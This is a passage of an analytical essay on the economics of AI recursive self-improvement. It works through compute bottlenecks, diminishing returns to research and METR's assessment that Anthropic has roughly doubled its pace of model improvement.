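An AI that did research as well as the best people would speed up AI progress, but the speedup might happen only once. Cleverer AI doesn't give a lab more chips, and research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term RSI only for feedback above a certain strength. The two sides of this debate mostly agree that there is some feedback but disagree about whether it is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how strong it would have to be.

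### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 80 hours' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does a share *a* of the work at *s* times the old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Making the AI a hundred times as fast raises the speed-up only to 4.8, and an AI that took no time at all would raise it only to 5, because the remaining 20 hours of work would still take 20 hours.

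Economists have found something similar for growth as a whole. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a finding by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of the work, growth stays steady.

The limit therefore matters if Narayanan is right that people will keep doing the work between tasks, but it would disappear if AI became the superhuman researcher the forecasters describe. A lab could also avoid the limit before then by doing less of the slow work, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with code review.

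### Waiting for chips

Labs can't skip experiments so easily, and experiments need chips. Whether more labour can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI's output and human effort. If it is above 1, a lab can replace chips with labour more or less indefinitely. If it is below 1, labour and compute are "gross complements", and extra labour adds almost nothing once every chip is busy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains that self-improvement would then fizzle out for lack of compute, however much AI labour the lab had.

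The standard formula, with labour L and compute K carrying equal weight, is

research effort = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. Set both inputs to 1, leave compute there, and let AI supply more and more labour. If σ is below 1, research effort rises towards a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). That is 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 for an elasticity of 0.8.

Unlimited labour is an extreme case, so the table shows what a lab would gain from fifty times the labour on the same chips. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel says that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, including nights and weekends, would do about fifty times as much work a week as a person.

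| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 50 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 4.5× | 16× |
| 0.9 | 5.7× | 512× |
| 1 | 7.1× | no ceiling |

With fifty times the labour, elasticities of substitution of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 between labour and compute give fairly similar results. The results differ widely only with amounts of AI labour that no lab has yet had. With a million times the labour, the gains would be about 14-fold, 88-fold and 1,000-fold. Even good data from today's labs might therefore not show whether limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

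Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight is a third, the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5.

Nobody has measured the elasticity well. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but a later paper by Cunningham and others, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. They could more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

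Compute might be less of a constraint than the low elasticities imply, for two reasons. Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab can put more thought into designing and choosing its experiments, so that it needs fewer. The forecasters rely on much the same reasoning for their multipliers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a lab triples its efficiency, chips that used to run ten experiments can run thirty.

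The efficiency argument works only if experiments don't need increasing amounts of compute. Researchers may learn little about a large model by testing a small one, so if labs keep making their newest models larger, useful tests may need more compute too. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments' compute needs rise in this way.

Some evidence suggests that algorithms have improved faster at large scale. The efficiency of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, has grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only labs with enough training compute to use them, so a lab with a fixed number of chips would stop improving however good its AI researchers were. But labs may have found algorithms that suit big training runs because they expected to have more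 chips each year. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might find algorithms that work better with the chips they had.

### When each discovery makes the next one harder

Even with no shortage of chips, the loop has to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Economists who study innovation often write

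dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, software improves by a constant amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

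Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort R rises in proportion to software efficiency S, because software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of R gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β). The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

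With β = 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, relative to the previous one | Tenth doubling, relative to the first | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 | 30 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 4.7 months |

At r = 1.3 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 5.3 months, which no real lab could achieve. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on β as well. If λ is 0.65 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.3, but each doubling takes about 0.90 times as long as the last instead of 0.81.

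Automating research can have a large effect even if r is below 1, because progress may start from a much higher speed. Suppose software normally triples each year, β is 1, and full automation makes research five times as fast on its first day. With r at 0.7, the lab gets about three years of normal progress in the first year and about a year and a half in the second. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum with a similar result of 3.5 years of progress in the first year at r = 0.7, with no growth in compute. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there will be no runaway loop, several years of AI progress could still happen in one.

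An r above 1 does not guarantee near-vertical growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that models borrowed from economics make such growth look easier to reach than it is. They leave out the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.3. The next doublings should take about 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7 months. But if a lab needs at least two months to train a new model and put it to work, the fifth doubling and all later ones would take two months each. That is extremely fast, but software would not approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time fell rapidly towards zero.

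### What past research suggests about r

Researchers estimate r from past decades, when people did the research. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the formula implies that r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency and research effort both tripled every year, r would be 1.

Eth and Davidson used evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that progress driven by software alone is more likely than not to accelerate. Davidson then built a fuller simulation with Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation holds compute fixed and makes AI labour proportional to the level of software, as in the formula above. Its other main inputs are the initial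 speed-up from automation and the distance to the effective limits of software.

These papers don't independently support one another, since Davidson and Houlden say that both their estimates and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on a single 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues. One reader objected on LessWrong that half the inputs to the slope of the takeoff came from asking five lab employees to guess, and that the paper didn't justify its figure for diminishing returns to parallel labour. The reader worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence.

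The most useful check is Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values on both sides of 1, so the estimates don't settle whether the loop would die away or take off. Ho and Whitfill also found serious problems with the data on both research effort and its results.

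Limited compute can raise the value that r has to exceed for progress to accelerate. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and a doubling of software doubles the labour but not the number of experiments. Research effort then rises by 41% instead of 100%, and r has to be above 2. If labour's weight is only a third, r has to be above 3. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate, as Eth and Davidson suggest, the threshold goes back to 1. An r of 1.3 would be enough only in this last case.

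The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue against an explosion. According to Noah Smith's summary on Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more research money than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds, since Eth and Davidson also accept diminishing returns. Each doubling of software requires about 70% more research effort at r = 1.3 and about 170% more at r = 0.7. A rising cost per unit of progress is consistent with both values, so what matters is how steeply it rises.

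### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop as it runs now, while people still do much of the work. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In the loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which raises research effort, which in turn produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage rise in its output for a 1% rise in its input. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities exceeds 1.

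They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, so they set the return to research, the equivalent of r, to 1. From data on past models, they estimate that tripling efficiency at fixed compute adds about 7 ECI points. They found almost no evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add, which is about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

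As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which comes to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably below 9% a point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

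The 15% threshold is much less certain than the comparison makes it look. It depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several estimates of that rate. Only the estimate changes in the table; the rest of the calculation stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
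| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all of model development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all of model development) | 2.1 | 7% |

The last estimate, which Ho published in 2026, would put the threshold below the 9% in the rough check. The loop would then already sustain itself if the fourfold figure were right, but not if staff were only twice as productive, which works out at about 4% a point. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster without a matching rise in progress, the return to research is lower.

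Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing number from what labs spend. Earlier work implies that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30% more AI labour. How much that adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the gain in AI labour is 30%, that share would have to be about half to meet the threshold, and if the gain is 15%, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall slightly short. Nobody outside the labs knows the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

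They expect the response to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over sixteen points could therefore understate the response at the most recent ones. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but may become so soon.

The acceleration might also be temporary. In one version of their model, AI improves only one of two algorithms that a training run needs. If the total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, the gains shrink as the improved algorithm takes up a smaller share of it, just as the 20 untouched hours came to dominate the 100-hour project. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double that efficiency.

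### Why Naam thinks the loop is much weaker

In his September guest post, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply a gap of less than a factor of two.

One reason for a larger gap is that faster staff don't speed up research in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues point this out but don't adjust their 9% for it. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort by about 1.6 times, or 3% per ECI point, and the loop is about five times too weak. If staff are only twice as productive, it is about eleven times too weak. Naam may have reached his figure another way, but applying the paper's own caveats also gives it.

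Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he is sceptical that this leads to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. His estimate has the same weakness as the 15% threshold, because it describes a loop in which people still do much of the research, whereas the forecasters' claim is about what happens when people no longer do. If the AI did everything except supply chips, its share of research effort would be much larger than today, and the loop would be stronger. How much stronger depends mostly on how well thinking can replace experiments.

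### A thousand copies of the same researcher

The 15% threshold covers only improvement in the AI's quality. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that running more copies of the AI adds a second loop. AI reduces the compute needed to run the models, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, which help improve the algorithms. Together the two loops could be self-sustaining even if neither is alone. How much the extra copies add depends on λ.

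An AI company that goes from one researcher to fifty makes fifty times the progress if λ is 1, about seven times if λ is 0.5, and about three times if it is 0.3. The herding argument in "AI as Normal Technology" bears on λ, because λ is low if extra researchers mostly crowd into the same few ideas. The paper cites a study by Johan Chu and James Evans that covers more than a billion citations in 241 subjects.

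In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander answers that conformity is a possible risk for AI research "as well as for everything else". A stronger answer, consistent with his, is that the estimates of r come from the history of AI research, where human researchers have always herded, so the estimates already include any loss from human herding. Herding weakens the forecasters' case only if AIs herd more than people did. That would lower λ, and r would fall in proportion. If r is 1 and λ is a third lower for AIs than for people, r drops to 0.67.

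There is some evidence that returns diminish as AI research agents are given more money or run in larger numbers. METR compared agents with human programmers on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point at which they stalled is unreliable. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and finds that large numbers solve many problems faster but add little on harder ones. He says the gains are far smaller than models predicting an intelligence explosion assume, but that the data are thin. In Interconnects'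 *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects the same of whole labs, with more loss and repetition as they add agents and compute.

If AI researchers are as persistent and widely read as Patel describes, they would instead have a higher λ than people. The NanoGPT result is evidence against this for now, but it covers one generation of agents on one task that people had already worked over thoroughly. Herding is also a weaker objection to gains from better AI than to gains from more AI. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may all miss an idea that one excellent researcher would see, and the forecasters expect each generation to be better as well as more numerous. The evidence against swarms therefore weakens the case for a strong feedback loop driven by the number of AI researchers, but leaves open how strong a loop driven by their quality will become.

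### Buying more chips

Most of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, which is reasonable for an explosion that takes months but not for one that takes years. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which are used to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies, and that it can produce acceleration even where the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Forethought thinks an explosion that includes chip design and manufacturing is very likely to accelerate eventually, but it expects longer delays at each stage.

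This slower loop also depends on conditions outside the lab. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending more on compute can also make a weak software loop look strong. Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to its compute spending, which has been growing even faster than its models' abilities.

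## Has AI sped up progress at the labs?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for the loop to sustain itself, but they had almost no evidence of how much it helps now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate led the forecasters to bring their dates forward in November.

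Measuring how much AI has sped up a lab requires comparing its actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. Compute, staff and AI help have all been growing together, and each speeds up research. If progress doubles, that alone isn't enough to tell which of the three caused it. The cleanest test would be to take AI away from randomly chosen teams for a few months, but companies racing each other are unlikely to do that.

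Steady progress is also ambiguous, because research gets harder over time. A lab that keeps progressing at the same rate may be getting no help from AI, or enough help to offset the growing difficulty. The companies hold the data that would distinguish these cases, such as how much compute went into each training run and how good the unreleased models are.

### The public trend

Outsiders mostly rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even though they have taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. The method is rather like comparing students who sat different exams. If enough other students sat both, an examiner can work out which was harder and adjust everyone's marks.

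The best score on the index was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI, which maintains the index, estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate was about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. One unusually strong or weak release could produce that increase of a third, and the overall trend since 2024 is close to a straight line.

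Epoch AI did find an earlier speedup in the index, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI was doing very little AI research in 2024, so the speedup must have had other causes, probably including the reasoning models that OpenAI and others introduced around then. Labs can evidently almost double their pace without AI doing the research, so another doubling would not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

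Revenue, another public series, does seem to be accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

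An industry-wide trend can also hide an acceleration at one company. Epoch AI's line follows the best model released by any company, so if Anthropic doubled its pace while catching up with OpenAI, the line might hardly change.

### What Anthropic had said

Before November, Anthropic's own reports were the main source on the company. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its case about the risks of automated research. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey used as part of the evidence. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

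Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2".

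The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a stronger claim after reading the November assessment. She thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

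In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

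Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute in many areas, and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. It held about fifteen interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases because it considered the data too sensitive. METR believes the two employees who worked most closely with it were the company's best-informed researchers on this question.

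METR used AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, for the main measurement. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so a model's AECI score isn't comparable with its score on Epoch's index. Anthropic's method detects a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

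By this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR combined this with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

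METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks these models settle the matter, because with only the released models one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

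### Compute and AI's share

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already adding compute quickly before October 2025, so the old rate of progress includes the benefit of that growth. Training compute would have had to start growing even faster to explain a doubling. METR had Anthropic's compute figures, and it is more confident in this conclusion than in almost any other in the assessment.

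Setting aside training compute, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself, so the speedup from AI depends on how large that increase was.

| Anthropic's pace, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused half the increase | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 80% of it |
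|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (near the low end) | 1.15× | 1.24× |
| 1.9× (AECI estimate) | 1.45× | 1.72× |
| 3× (near the high end) | 2× | 2.6× |

The forecasters' figure of 1.7 is in the middle row of the last column. These speed-ups are relative to a period when AI already helped a little, so the speed-up over having no AI would be somewhat larger. The results depend heavily on the two uncertain numbers. With the low estimate and a half share, AI would have made Anthropic 15% faster, which few people on either side would find remarkable.

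### What the staff think

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

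Even so, staff could be twelve times as productive while the company moves only twice as fast. If labour has a weight of one third in research, compute has the other two thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, then twelve times the labour makes research about 2.3 times as fast. Doubling the staff productivity gain from sixfold to twelvefold would add only about 26% to the pace. The weight of one third is uncertain, so this calculation makes the poll results plausible but doesn't confirm them.

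METR's Thomas Kwa tried to base his estimate on code instead of opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. In one simple model of this kind, where coding counts for a third of a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is exactly 2. If coding counts for half, output is 2.8 times as high.

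Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His conclusion depends on each new line of code being as useful as an old one. Demirer and colleagues found far larger gains in lines of code than in releases, so AI may write much more code to get the same result. If half the new code at Anthropic were unnecessary, the first calculation would give 1.6.

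An outside estimate from the spring was lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. These figures cover only engineering, so the implied speed-up of the whole lab would have been smaller. METR's estimate for October suggests that either the speed-up grew a lot in about half a year or one of the two estimates is wrong.

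### How far to trust the doubling

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, while METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

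Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication. His post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says of AI's effect that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. By 23 November, METR had listed no follow-up among its updates.

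His defence is reasonable, but outsiders must either accept METR's 80% because METR saw the evidence, or set it aside because they can't examine the reasoning. METR has a good reputation and no obvious motive to exaggerate. Anthropic, which chose what to remove, was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. But it had said publicly in August that its speed-up was less than 2, so it hadn't been claiming as much as it could.

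METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up, which fits the steady trend on Epoch's public index better than an industry-wide doubling would.

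AECI also consists largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that AI agents excel at raising scores on such benchmarks, so progress on AECI may have sped up more than progress on messier work. METR accepts that its estimate might be too high for this reason. But it also found signs that AECI has at times understated growth in the models' real-world impact, so the estimate could instead be too low.

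The objection about spending on compute is harder to settle. Sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to its compute budget, and METR's answer is about training compute. A lab also uses chips for experiments and for running the AI agents that help its staff. METR had figures on spending on agents, but its statement about compute doesn't cover that spending. The pundit Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the compute that ordinary customers use. If much of the speed-up comes from running ever more agents, AI is still causing it, but it depends on Anthropic using more chips. That would make it poor evidence for a software explosion, in which progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays fixed.

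### One jump or a rising rate

A doubled pace could mean that AI help rose once and leveled off, or that it is still rising every month, and these would lead to very different futures. METR's method can't show which is happening because it compares one straight line with another, which gives a single new slope but not whether that slope is still getting steeper.

Cunningham and colleagues' model of research shows the difference between a one-time boost from AI and a continuing one. Suppose software and research effort both normally triple every year, and progress gets harder just fast enough to keep the pace constant. AI then doubles research effort overnight and never improves again. The pace doubles too, but the lab now uses up ideas twice as fast, and after a year the pace is only 1.2 times the old one. To keep the doubled pace for the whole year, research effort would have to grow ninefold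 instead of threefold.

| What happens after the pace first doubles | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Progress in the two years, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help stops growing | 1.2× | 1.1× | 2.6 |
| The pace stays doubled | 2× | 2× | 4 |
| The pace doubles again every year | 4× | 8× | 8.7 |

The speedup from a one-off improvement in AI would therefore fade, at least if ideas get harder to find this quickly. Under the same assumptions, a single jump could produce Anthropic's year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, but only if research effort had jumped about 3.5-fold in October 2025, and the pace would by now have fallen to about 1.3 times the old rate. METR believes that AI's contribution has grown over the year and that other causes mattered more at the start, so a single jump from AI is unlikely. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates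 have risen further recently.

The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence that the rate is rising, because Anthropic said "at least" 1.5 and the confidence interval around METR's 1.9 includes both of the others. A clearer test would be to apply the same method again in a year, with October 2026 as a second dividing point. The slope after that date would match the slope before it if AI help were only keeping up with the growing difficulty of research, and would be clearly steeper if the forecasters are right.

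Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. If weak recursion means that AI helps people build better AI, and strong recursion means a loop that accelerates without people, METR has good evidence of the first at Anthropic but has not found the second. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that work done entirely by AI will soon matter more. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Ball has a stake in how people use these terms, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and is trying to build an automated researcher, but the distinction is still useful.

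### What the finding does to each side's case

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that labs quickly start using their models and that this speeds up research, not just coding. The forecasters' argument depends on both, and the second looked weak when they graded their own predictions in February. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in October 2026 falls between the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 and its 3 for January 2027. thezvi says that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

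The finding is weaker support for the steps that make the forecasters' scenario extreme. AI that assists people is not yet choosing the experiments, and a doubled pace doesn't show that the returns to research, r, are above 1. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend to a superhuman researcher in 2027, which assumes that the trend will continue when AI goes from assisting people to replacing them.

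In September, Narayanan predicted only a moderate speed-up for AI research, like the one in software engineering. A doubling is more than that, although the low end of METR's range, 1.3, matches what Demirer and colleagues found for software releases. METR's account supports his point that faster progress isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement, because most of the acceleration it describes comes from people with better tools. The evidence also fits his and Kapoor's expectation that AI would speed up work whose results are easy to check, since AECI mostly measures that kind of progress.

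Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the AI community is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement has become harder to defend since they made it in September 2025. If AI has made one leading lab 1.7 times as fast, it accounts for roughly 40% of that lab's pace and is already improving AI to a degree that matters. They can still say that full automation is distant, but they would need to identify what prevents it inside the lab.

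METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is its main reason for thinking that progress could accelerate further. But METR has little confidence in the finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that some bottlenecks appear only after earlier ones are gone, and a study of the next twelve months would probably miss those.

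## Would faster progress inside labs overcome limits outside them?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to the forecasters is that AI will run into obstacles that better AI can't remove. They would expect this even if METR is right in estimating that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and even if the pace doubled again. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that recursive self-improvement (RSI) won't lead to superintelligence because technical improvements can't overcome the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying powerful AI systems".

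Limits on building AI and limits on deploying it need separate arguments. A lab might well build a system that hospitals then take decades to adopt. The claim that the lab couldn't build the system at all is much stronger.

### Limits that a better design can't remove

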